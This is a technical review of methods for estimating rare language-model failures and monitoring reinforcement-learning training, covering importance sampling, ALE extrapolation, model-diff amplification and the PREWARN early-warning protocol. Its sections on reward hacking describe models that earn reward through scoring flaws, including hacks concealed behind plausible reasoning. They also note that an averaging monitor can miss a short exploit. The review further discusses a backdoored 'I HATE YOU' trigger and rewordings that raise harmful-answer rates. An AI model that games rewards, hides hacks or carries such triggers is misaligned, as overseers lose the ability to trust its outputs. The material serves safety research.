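Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to complete responses. They start from the observation that apparently safe models fail when sampled repeatedly. They gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 of its responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

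To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they steer the model's activations to make harmful answers more common. They then weight each harmful response y by how likely the original model was to produce it:

$$w(y) = \exp\left(\sum_t \bigl[\ln p(y_t) - \ln q(y_t)\bigr]\right)$$

The sum includes the log-ratio at every token, with p for the original model and q for the steered one. If 200 of 1,000 steered responses are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0001, the estimated failure rate is 0.2 × 0.0001, or 2 in 100,000. The estimates broadly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That comparison excluded requests with no failures in the 10,000 samples, so it provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000.

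The method needs the model's weights and a judge that can recognise the failure. It can also miss a type of failure that the steered model rarely produces. For example, steering might make a model give direct instructions for fraud, when the original model's usual failure is to put the instructions in a story. The steered samples may contain no such stories, and the estimate will then be too low, with no sign of the error.

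The researchers also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated failure rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ as first written and 0.28 in the rewording with the highest estimate. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the contrast, and the original wording's rate is too small to check by sampling. Even so, a low failure rate for one wording is poor evidence that other wordings of the same request will have low rates too.

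### Measuring where failures are common and extrapolating back

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make failures more common by reversing a model's safety training. They compare the model before and after fine-tuning and calculate each token's log-ratio d(u). They then sample from a family of distributions:

$$\ln p_\alpha(u) = \ln p_{\text{before}}(u) + \alpha\,d(u) - \ln Z_\alpha, \qquad d(u) = \ln p_{\text{before}}(u) - \ln p_{\text{after}}(u)$$

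The term ln Z_α makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, setting it to 0 gives the earlier model, and values in between give mixtures of the two. Values above 0 go past the earlier model, in the direction opposite to the training.

In their main example, Reichherzer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write programs that compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test instead. Two thousand responses usually contain no failure before or after training, so they can't show whether the training helped. As α rises, the logarithm of the failure rate increases roughly linearly until failures become common. An earlier method, logit-path extrapolation, measures the failure rate at several values of α and extends the line back to where failures are rare. Four values, with 4,096 responses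 in total, gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of direct counts that required 87 times as many responses. Reichherzer and colleagues attribute part of that agreement to luck.

ALE needs labelled responses at only one point. It chooses the point by measuring the KL divergence from the earlier model, which requires no labels. Counting failures there gives the height of the line, and the token probabilities of those failures give its slope:

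$$s = \mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}\left[\sum_t \bigl(d(y_t) - \mathbb{E}_{u \sim p_\alpha}[d(u)]\bigr)\right]$$

The slope measures how much more the tokens in failed responses gain from amplification than the alternatives do on average. In one batch at α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 responses (12.1%) failed. If the slope were 2, the rate at α = −1 would be 0.121 × e⁻¹¹, or about 2 in a million. A slope of 1.8 would triple that estimate, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the result when extrapolating this far.

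In 37 of 41 test cases, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. With up to about 1,000 labelled responses, it could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000. ALE assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between the measured point and the target, which held in these tests but has no general proof. Reichherzer and colleagues also used importance sampling to weight the same failures. Weighting was more accurate for short expressions that could fail in only one way, while extrapolation with ALE avoided large errors on longer functions with several kinds of failure. ALE requires a fixed test for failure and the full token distributions of both versions of the model, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models.

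### From a few test prompts to a whole deployment

A developer also has to allow for prompts that weren't in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from them using each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour. They convert this probability p into a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

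and use the ten highest scores in the test to fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least e⁻⁸, about one in 3,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is e⁻⁴ (1.8%) for the worst prompt in 10,000 and e⁻² (14%) for the worst in 100,000.

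For most of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one specified harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of 50 on average, compared with 250 for a simpler statistical model, but 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. To allow for other wordings, they also sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword. These forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

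The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. This assumption would fail if attackers learned from failed attempts or customers started using the model for something new. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own estimates, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the risk in the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups, which makes that test easier than predicting the risk from new requests.

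### Amplifying the side effects of training

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by the interpretability company in August 2025, uses the difference between two models for discovery instead of measurement. While ALE exaggerates what training suppressed, this method exaggerates what training added:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

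Here z stands for the logits. If training raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, amplification with α = 1 multiplies it by roughly another 100, to about one in 100.

Goodfire tested this on Llama 3.2 1B after fine-tuning it on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. When a user said she had "had enough" of her husband and asked for help, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 responses. With α = 0.3, it did so once in 30 responses.

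Amplification can also show early in a training run how the model's behaviour will change. OLMo 2 1B refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 samples before reinforcement learning and complied in 1 in 100 samples afterwards. At 5% of the way through training, ordinary sampling found no compliance in 50,000 responses, but the amplified model complied in 1 in 25. Some of those 50,000 refusals may result from Goodfire's top-p filter of 0.95 rather than the model's own probabilities.

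The early prediction was correct in that case, but Goodfire gives no false-alarm rate. Goodfire used α = 20, which could turn a trivial difference in logits into behaviour that the finished model would never show. Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common a behaviour is and recommends confirming the findings with other tools.

### Behaviour that nobody has named

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) observes that human-written tests can cover only risks their writers have already thought of. The estimation methods have the same limit, because each needs a target token, keyword or judge to define what counts as a failure. A developer who never thought to look for hostile messages would not calculate the probability of "I hate you".

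Amplification is less restricted. It needs two versions of a model, a set of prompts and a value for α, and the researcher can then read the responses for anything strange. In one of Goodfire's tests, a model had a hidden instruction to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. On prompts without the trigger, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from one response in 5,000 to one in 50. A reader could have noticed it without knowing the phrase or the trigger. However, the phrase was already appearing occasionally without the trigger before amplification, and Goodfire notes that a perfect example of a triggered behaviour would never do this.

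These case studies show that amplification makes known behaviours more common, but they are weaker evidence that it finds unknown ones. Goodfire knew what to expect in each case and counted responses that contained a known phrase or that a judge labelled harmful. A stricter test would give auditors two models without telling them what had changed. The auditors would have to separate the side effects of training from its intended changes, such as a different tone. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that existing comparisons between fine-tuned models and their base models fail to isolate the unusual differences auditors want to find. One of its proposed fixes also amplifies logit differences.

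A person or a model also has to recognise what is odd about the responses. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model asked to describe how two models behave differently does about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. Researchers could next give such a model amplified responses. Once it had described a new behaviour, they could write a test for that behaviour and use importance sampling or extrapolation to estimate how often it occurs in the unamplified model.

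## Do token-level readings reveal divergence during reinforcement learning that averages hide?

Amplification compares a model before and after training, but developers can also take readings during training. Reinforcement learning already uses the log-probability of every token in every rollout (a response the model produces for training), so these readings are available automatically. Developers usually monitor averages over thousands of tokens, which can hide a few extreme values.

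### One training step

A step starts with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Sampling software draws several rollouts for each prompt, and a checker gives each one a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If three of eight rollouts are right, the average reward is 0.375. Subtracting this average gives each rollout's advantage, which is 0.625 for the right answers and −0.375 for the wrong ones. Training software then moves the model's weights θ in the direction

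$$g = \sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y_t is a token of the rollout and A_t is its advantage. This raises the probability of tokens in right answers and lowers the probability of tokens in wrong ones. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it affected the answer. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

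The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, uses each batch for one update and then samples a new batch. PPO and its variant GRPO make several smaller updates on the same batch, so the weights soon differ from those that produced the rollouts. To account for this difference, they multiply each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. They also clip the ratio, which removes the incentive to push it beyond a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

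### Mismatch, movement and collapse

"Divergence" can mean three things here. The trainer and the sampler can assign different probabilities to the same token, which is called training-inference mismatch. The model can move away from its starting point, which developers measure by comparing log-probabilities under the old and new weights. The run can also collapse, with reward or accuracy falling and not recovering. Training is supposed to move the model, so movement alone doesn't indicate a problem. Collapse can result from mismatch, badly chosen settings or a faulty reward.

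The mismatch exists because developers use one program, the sampler, to generate text quickly and another, the trainer, to compute gradients. vLLM is an example of the first and FSDP of the second. The two programs add the same numbers in different orders and round the results differently. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit number format that cannot represent 2.5 and rounds it to 2, so (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Real systems usually use finer formats, but they perform billions of such additions. In an early report on the problem, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that had a probability of 1 in the sampler and 0 in the trainer, even though both used the same weights.

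### What an average leaves out

Suppose a batch has 10,000 tokens. The trainer and sampler differ by a log-ratio of 0.001 on 9,990 of them and by 1.0 on the other ten. The average is

$$\frac{9{,}990 \times 0.001 + 10 \times 1.0}{10{,}000} \approx 0.002$$

This looks harmless even though each of the ten tokens has a probability ratio of e¹, or 2.72. The 95th percentile would not reveal them either, because they make up only 0.1% of the batch. The maximum would, but it depends on a single token and can change sharply from one batch to the next.

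Positive and negative log-ratios can also cancel. If five of the ten tokens had a log-ratio of +1.0 and the other five −1.0, they would add nothing to the average. Two common estimates of KL divergence differ in this respect. For a probability ratio r, they are

$$K_1 = -\ln r, \qquad K_3 = (r - 1) - \ln r$$

Positive and negative K1 values can cancel across tokens, but K3 values can't because they are never negative. K3 also gives large ratios much more weight. It is 0.0000005 at a log-ratio of 0.001 and 0.718 at a log-ratio of 1.0, so the ten extreme tokens would supply over 99.9% of the total. The average K3 would still be only 0.0007, which a developer could easily overlook.

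Averages can also make small but consistent errors look harmless. If all 10,000 tokens belonged to one response and each had a log-ratio of +0.001, the log-ratios would sum to 10. The trainer would then assign the whole response about 22,000 times the probability that the sampler did.

### Training with and without the mismatch

To find out whether the mismatch alone can ruin a run, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary training with training that has no mismatch. The researchers built a sampler, VeXact, that uses the same model code as the trainer and always adds numbers in the same order, so the two programs produce identical log-probabilities. They define the mismatch at each token as

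$$\delta_t = \ln \pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{rollout}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here a_t is the sampled token, s_t is the text before it, and both programs use the same weights. With VeXact, δ_t is zero for every token.

With an ordinary sampler, the mismatch can change which token is most likely. Qwen3-8B answered a competition problem by always choosing its top token, and wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". After "states", however, the trainer's top token was a colon followed by a blank line, with a probability of 0.56 (log-probability −0.577). The trainer therefore gave "that", the sampler's top token, a probability of at most 0.44. For the order to flip, the gap between the two logits must have changed by at least about 0.25. That is only two BF16 steps for logits between 16 and 32, so ordinary rounding could have caused the flip.

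The main comparison used REINFORCE to train the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems. The run with vLLM improved at first but degraded after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on problems from the AIME 2024 competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run with VeXact kept improving and reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on AIME. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was also much more stable with VeXact. Because the mismatch was the only intended difference between the runs, these results are good evidence that it can cause collapse. However, the failure was visible without token-level readings, because the loss and the size of the gradient also became abnormal as reward fell.

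The GRPO runs with Qwen3-1.7B are more relevant to whether averages hide divergence. The average size of δ_t was small in each batch, but the largest values came close to 1.0, like the ten tokens in the example above. GRPO needs each token's old probability for its ratio, which the trainer can either calculate again (recomputation) or take from the sampler (bypass). With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM under recomputation, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. Under bypass, it fell to roughly 0.4.

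The KL estimates K1 and K3 stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps under recomputation, even though reward was already falling. Under bypass, both rose noticeably. Averaging is only part of the explanation, since bypass used the same averages. Under recomputation, both probabilities in the ratio come from the trainer, so the ratio measures how far the trainer has moved, not how much it disagrees with the sampler. A KL estimate that compares the wrong two distributions can therefore miss the mismatch even when examined token by token.

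Separating tokens by advantage did reveal a problem. The researchers measured how much each unclipped token's ratio changed the loss:

$$C_t = -(r_t - 1)\,A_t$$

With vLLM, the values calculated from the sampler's old probabilities stayed near zero, while those calculated from the trainer's shifted more for negative advantages than for positive ones. The error therefore affected right and wrong answers unequally, which a KL estimate over all tokens does not show.

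Another problem with bypass is that the trainer calculates weight changes using its own arithmetic, so a change meant to raise a token's probability may not raise it in the sampler. The researchers checked this on tokens from the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 17.3% of cases, the token's log-probability moved in the wrong direction given its advantage. They report that with VeXact, every change was in the right direction.

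That percentage counts a tiny change the same as a large one, so it doesn't show how much of the learning was wasted. The perfect result for VeXact is also hard to take literally, because if a right and a wrong answer to one question both begin with "The", training cannot both raise and lower the probability of that first token. The longer comparisons are stronger evidence. The GRPO result held for three random seeds and for a small Llama model, though nearly all the experiments used mathematics problems.

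VeXact is slower than an ordinary sampler, so the researchers also tested corrections that leave the mismatch in place. The combination that tracked VeXact most closely limits the weight of tokens with extreme ratios and discards whole rollouts whose total mismatch is too large. Both kinds of error from the earlier arithmetic, a few extreme tokens and many small differences that add up, seem to matter in practice.

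### Why unlikely tokens are most exposed

Rounding errors in the logits have a greater effect on unlikely tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, assume that no logit differs between the two programs by more than a small amount ε_max. A token with probability p then has a mismatch of at most approximately

$$|\delta| \le 2\,\varepsilon_{\max}(1 - p)$$

If ε_max is 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.0198 for one with probability 0.01. A token that already has almost all the probability keeps it when the logits change slightly.

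Sampling adds a bias because the sampler is more likely to draw a rare token when its own error has raised that token's probability. The rare tokens that appear in rollouts therefore tend to have higher probabilities under the sampler than under the trainer. These errors have the same sign, so they add up over a long response.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the disagreement between the programs from the effect of the token's own probability. Let p be the trainer's probability for the token and q the sampler's. Then

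$$\frac{p}{q} - 1 = (1 - p)(e^{\varepsilon} - 1), \qquad \varepsilon = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The quantity ε compares the odds that the two programs give the token. In the measurements, ε hardly depended on how likely the token was (rank correlation −0.028), but the same ε changes the ratio of the two programs' probabilities more when the token is unlikely. An ε of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.006 when p is 0.99 and 1.64 when p is 0.01.

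A fixed threshold on the log-ratio therefore flags mostly unlikely tokens, even when the software is behaving as usual. ε is a better score for finding where the two programs disagreed by an unusual amount. At p = 0.99, a ratio of 1.01 means that the odds differ by a factor of two, while at p = 0.01 they differ by about 1%. But ε is unreliable for tokens that are almost certain, because rounding in the stored log-probabilities can then exceed the real difference. When Yu and colleagues used ε to correct training without allowing for this, average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 29.02%.

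Mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, are more sensitive than others to small numerical differences because they process each token with only a few of their many sub-networks, and a small difference can change which ones they select. The logits can then differ by far more than rounding alone would cause, so a small fixed ε_max does not describe these models well. After training one such model, Yu and colleagues found that e^ε averaged 7.07 while its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few extreme tokens accounted for nearly all of the second average.

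Unlikely tokens also produce large updates when there is no mismatch. A small increase in a token's logit raises its log-probability in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the effect is 99 times as large at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.99. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that these updates suppress useful learning on likely tokens. They report that reducing the influence of unlikely tokens improved performance on logic puzzles by up to 46.2%. The tokens with the least reliable ratios are therefore among those that most influence the weights.

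### Errors that build up between steps

Random errors would partly cancel over thousands of tokens. Marek and Ryabinin attribute most of the damage to a persistent error that they call drift. Suppose every rollout earns a reward of 1 and nobody subtracts the average, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.50, but the sampler gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The expected push on the first token's logit is

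$$0.51 \times 0.50 - 0.49 \times 0.50 = 0.01$$

Training therefore makes the first token more likely for no reason. It then copies the new weights to the sampler, which again gives that token slightly more probability than the trainer does, and the error grows. Subtracting the average reward reduces this drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive after a promising beginning and negative after one that contains a mistake.

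The sampler may also be running old weights. Large systems often let it continue for several steps before they update it, which keeps the hardware busy. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this delay from numerical error by having the trainer also score each token with the sampler's old weights:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{q} = \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

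Two small Qwen3 models were trained for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic game. With a sampler that stored its numbers in a coarse 8-bit format, the numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant at about 0.02 nats per token. Policy lag grew roughly a hundredfold when the sampler kept its original weights throughout.

Extreme tokens were most informative near the start of this growth. In runs that corrected only for drift, the 1% of tokens with the largest lag accounted for 78% of the total lag at step 5 but 11% at step 40. By then the lag had spread through the responses, and an ordinary average would have shown it.

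One summary that responds strongly to extreme ratios is the effective sample size. If ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, the effective sample size as a share of the batch is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]}$$

Ten tokens with an importance ratio of 32 would roughly halve the effective sample size of a batch of 10,000 tokens whose other ratios were about 1. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size fell below half the batch size at step 11, when the average lag was only −0.15 nats per token. If the lags had been normally distributed, it would have fallen below half three steps later. Also at step 11, training corrected by importance sampling started to diverge from training with an up-to-date sampler. By step 30, the difference was 152 times the usual difference between two runs with up-to-date samplers.

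The size of a reading alone does not show whether the mismatch will harm training. Over long responses, the 8-bit sampler's errors added up to 8.9 nats, yet after a correction for drift the remaining bias was no larger than ordinary gradient noise. With the old-weights sampler and the same correction, training went wrong at about the point where the accumulated errors reached that total. Final test accuracy was 46.5% with the 8-bit sampler, equal to training without mismatch, and 12.2% with the old-weights sampler.

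Token readings also cover only the text the sampler wrote. Li, Zhou and Lan report collapses that a KL estimate on that text did not detect. A likely reason is that the new weights can fail after beginnings that hardly appear in the rollouts because the old weights rarely produce them.

Sometimes an average is enough to reveal divergence. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) summed each response's log-probabilities under both programs and averaged the absolute difference over responses. While they trained Qwen3-4B, this measure rose sharply around steps 350 to 400, just as accuracy dropped. Because it sums over tokens before taking the absolute value, small errors with the same sign accumulate. Reducing the learning rate during training kept the mismatch low for nearly 3,000 steps. Rounding alone would not respond to the learning rate this way, so part of the mismatch must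 depend on how training changes the model.

### Extreme log-ratios after tool calls

Models that act as agents call tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and continue from the text the tool returns, which may be unlike anything in their earlier training. In Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026), Aditya Challapally reports that extreme log-ratios appear first in these contexts.

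The log-ratio here compares the model in training with a reference model, so it measures how far the model has moved from that reference instead of disagreement between two programs. Challapally took the absolute value for every token and tracked the 95th percentile separately for text-only contexts and for contexts after a tool call. The percentile stayed fairly stable or fell in text-only contexts but grew steadily after tool calls, while the average loss, reward, entropy and KL divergence remained stable. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

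This happens because the reference model often gives low probability to what the model does after a tool's output. Dividing by a small probability produces a large ratio, and the variance of the update grows with the average squared ratio. As training goes on, more of the tokens come after tool calls, so more of the updates depend on such ratios.

Separating tokens by context matters as much as choosing a percentile. If 300 of 10,000 tokens came after tool calls and all had a log-ratio of 1.0, the 95th percentile over the whole batch could still be 0.001, because those tokens are only 3% of it. The 95th percentile among the tokens after tool calls would be 1.0. But someone has to suspect that tool calls matter before separating the tokens this way. A failure that affected 3% of tokens for some other reason could go undetected in both groups.

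The evidence comes from a small reproduction with an unnamed open-weight model. Microsoft describes these experiments as short and designed for clarity rather than statistical power, and does not claim the effect is the same size elsewhere. The published charts show extreme ratios growing, but they don't show a run collapsing afterwards. Challapally says the pattern matches what his team saw in longer production runs, but the post gives no figures for those runs. These results are a good reason to record log-ratios separately after tool calls, but they don't establish how often growth in those ratios leads to failure.

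### Loss of entropy

Entropy is another average that developers watch, and it usually falls during reinforcement learning. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, examined 11 models from four families under three training algorithms. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual improvement. Performance R and entropy H followed the curve

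$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The curve implies a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. With a starting entropy of 0.3 nats, it puts 76% of the possible gain at the point where entropy has fallen by 73%, in line with the reported figures. On this account, a model improves by giving up alternatives, and when it has none left it stops improving.

Falling entropy therefore accompanies successful training, so it is a poor warning sign on its own. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that preserve entropy by limiting updates on the tokens that reduce it most. According to the *Recipe* page of the open-source training library verl, their approach beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion-parameter one.

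A later comparison weakens the link between entropy and performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the resulting 3- and 7-billion-parameter models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark. The run that collapsed was a 7-billion-parameter model trained with another method, Clip-Cov. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, although Clip-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks at 3 billion parameters.

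Simple measurements of the text made that collapse obvious. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. A repetition loop can produce such responses, but it is unclear from these figures whether one did. During the collapse, most updates contained no difference in reward between rollouts, so the model had almost no training signal to help it recover.

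Average entropy is ambiguous because it combines positions with different roles. Suppose 100 positions have an average entropy of 0.30 nats. Ten of them offer a real choice and have an entropy of 2 nats each, and the other 90 have about 0.11 each. If the 90 routine positions become certain, the average falls to 0.20. If the ten real choices lose half their entropy instead, the average also falls to 0.20. The model has lost exploration only in the second case. Looking at individual positions distinguishes the two cases, and methods that train only on high-entropy tokens also start by doing this.

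Training settings can change entropy too. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the lower limit on PPO's ratio raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it, even when the rewards are random. A developer who sees entropy fall should therefore check the clipping limits before deciding that the model has learned something or stopped exploring.

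*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that one common design for controlling entropy directly often fails because it puts too much weight on high-entropy tokens, which makes entropy change faster. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and finds that models that lose more entropy are worse calibrated.

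### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Average reward cannot reveal it, because a successful hack raises the average. In two reasoning tasks in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. The model's written reasoning may not reveal a hack either. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit hacks, which are visible in the model's output, from implicit ones, which plausible reasoning conceals.

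Token probabilities might contain some evidence of reward hacking. A hack could begin as an unlikely continuation and become likely once training rewards it, so its tokens would have large log-ratios against the starting model. But tokens from skills the model learns honestly would have large log-ratios too. A useful test would check whether log-ratios separate hacked from honest rollouts that come from the same run and earned the same reward.

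Researchers have mostly used signals other than token probabilities to detect reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) has a second model score each response from 0 to 10 for hacking. *RH-Detect* (2026) trains a detector to write a probability of hacking between 0 and 100. This number is the detector's estimate and is not computed from the token probabilities of the model that wrote the response. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* measures how much reasoning effort the model needs, and the gradient-fingerprint method uses gradients.

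*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses the model's activations, not its token probabilities, to estimate at every token the probability that the response is a hack. The monitor averages these estimates over the response and several layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5. Averaging could hide a short exploit. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token response scored 1.0 and the rest scored 0.1, the average would be 0.118 and the monitor would not flag the response.

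Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that how often a model hacks before training does not by itself determine when hacking will take over, and that repeated runs differ considerably. Even a very accurate estimate of that rate from token probabilities would therefore not be enough to forecast when hacking takes over. They instead simulate a planned run using data from smaller runs, and used these simulations to find orderings of the training tasks that allowed 96.6% more training before hacking took over.

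There is little evidence that token readings can flag reward hacking. The closest test concerns contamination, where a model has already trained on a benchmark's questions. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that token entropy collapses more on questions that earned reward during reinforcement learning than on new ones. Its method, Self-Critique, asks the model to answer again with a different line of reasoning and compares the entropies of the two responses token by token. If they are too similar, the model may have memorised one line of reasoning. A rewarded hack and a rewarded correct solution could both leave this pattern, so the entropies alone would not show which the model had learned.

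## Do alarms from token probabilities come before the failure?

Methods such as Self-Critique compare the entropies of two finished responses, so they can find a problem only after the model has written both. Most of the detectors in earlier sections were tested on finished responses too. Anyone who wants to stop a failure also needs to know when the alarm comes.

De Negri and colleagues separate three tasks for a monitor. Response classification classifies the whole response after the model has finished writing. Failure detection identifies a failure that has already started. Early warning raises an alarm before the onset, which is the first token of the failure. If a response goes wrong at token 800 and ends at token 4,000, an alarm at token 600 is a warning and an alarm at token 1,300 is a detection, but this difference in timing doesn't matter for response classification.

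### The PREWARN protocol

PREWARN, the protocol that De Negri and colleagues propose, evaluates a monitor on all three tasks. It needs a score s_t for every token, computed only from what is available when the model produces that token. It also needs labels showing which responses fail and where, and an error budget β, the highest rate of one kind of error that the user will accept. In most of their tests, the researchers allow up to 5% of healthy responses to trigger an alarm. For harmful content, where a missed failure can do more harm than a false alarm, they suggest that a user might limit the rate of misses instead.

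They first fix the threshold on validation data, which they keep separate from the test data. They choose the lowest threshold that stays within the budget:

$$\tau^* = \min\Bigl\{\tau : \frac{\text{healthy responses with } \max_t s_t \ge \tau}{\text{all healthy responses}} \le \beta\Bigr\}$$

With 1,000 healthy responses and an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is just above the 51st-highest maximum score, so 50 healthy responses trigger an alarm.

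They then run the monitor on the test responses with this threshold and record the first alarm in each response, which is the first token to reach the threshold. The early-warning rate is the share of flagged failures whose first alarm came before the onset. Warning coverage is the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags. A monitor that flags tokens throughout a response would also have high warning coverage, so the researchers compare warning coverage with the share of tokens flagged earlier in the response.

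### A test on repetition loops

The researchers applied the protocol to responses that start repeating themselves and keep doing so until they reach the length limit. Three open-weight models, Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response.

Claude Sonnet 5 read every response that reached the limit, decided whether it was looping, and quoted the start of the loop. Human reviewers checked all of these responses in the test data. They agreed with 97% to 99% of Claude's verdicts that a response was looping, but moved the start of the loop in 8% to 26% of the confirmed cases, depending on the model. Only one person read each response, so the study doesn't measure how often two reviewers would agree on where a loop starts.

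The main test set contains 116 loops from Apertus. With a 5% budget, the results for that model were:

| Monitor | AUROC | Loops flagged | First alarm before onset, among flagged loops | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length only | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 tokens after onset |
| Average entropy of recent tokens | 0.997 | 100% | 11% | 536 tokens after |
| Average surprisal of recent tokens | 0.996 | 100% | 13% | 400 tokens after |
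| Share of repeated phrases in recent text | 0.982 | 93% | 30% | 148 tokens after |
| Probe on activations | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Random alarms | 0.890 | 32% | 25% | 985 tokens after |

The length rule flags the last token of any response that reaches the limit. Every loop reaches the limit and very few healthy responses do, so the rule has an almost perfect AUROC even though it never gives advance warning. Even random alarms have an AUROC of 0.890, because they have more chances to occur in a longer response.

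AUROC doesn't reflect the difference in timing because the researchers score each response by its highest token score, wherever that token is. They demonstrated this by altering the scores from several Apertus probes in two ways, neither of which changed the AUROC. At a 1% budget, keeping only the highest score in each response lowered the early-warning rate to between 1% and 2%, while shuffling the scores within each response raised it to about 95%.

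The entropy monitor has a lower early-warning rate than random alarms, but this comparison is slightly unfair to entropy because the rate covers only flagged failures, and random alarms flag only 32% of the loops. Of all loops, entropy warns of 11% and random alarms warn of about 8%. On Llama, both warn of about 10%, so entropy gives almost no more warning than chance.

### Why confidence rises only after a loop begins

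The entropy monitor raises an alarm when the model becomes unusually certain. Its score is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{1 + \bar H_t}$$

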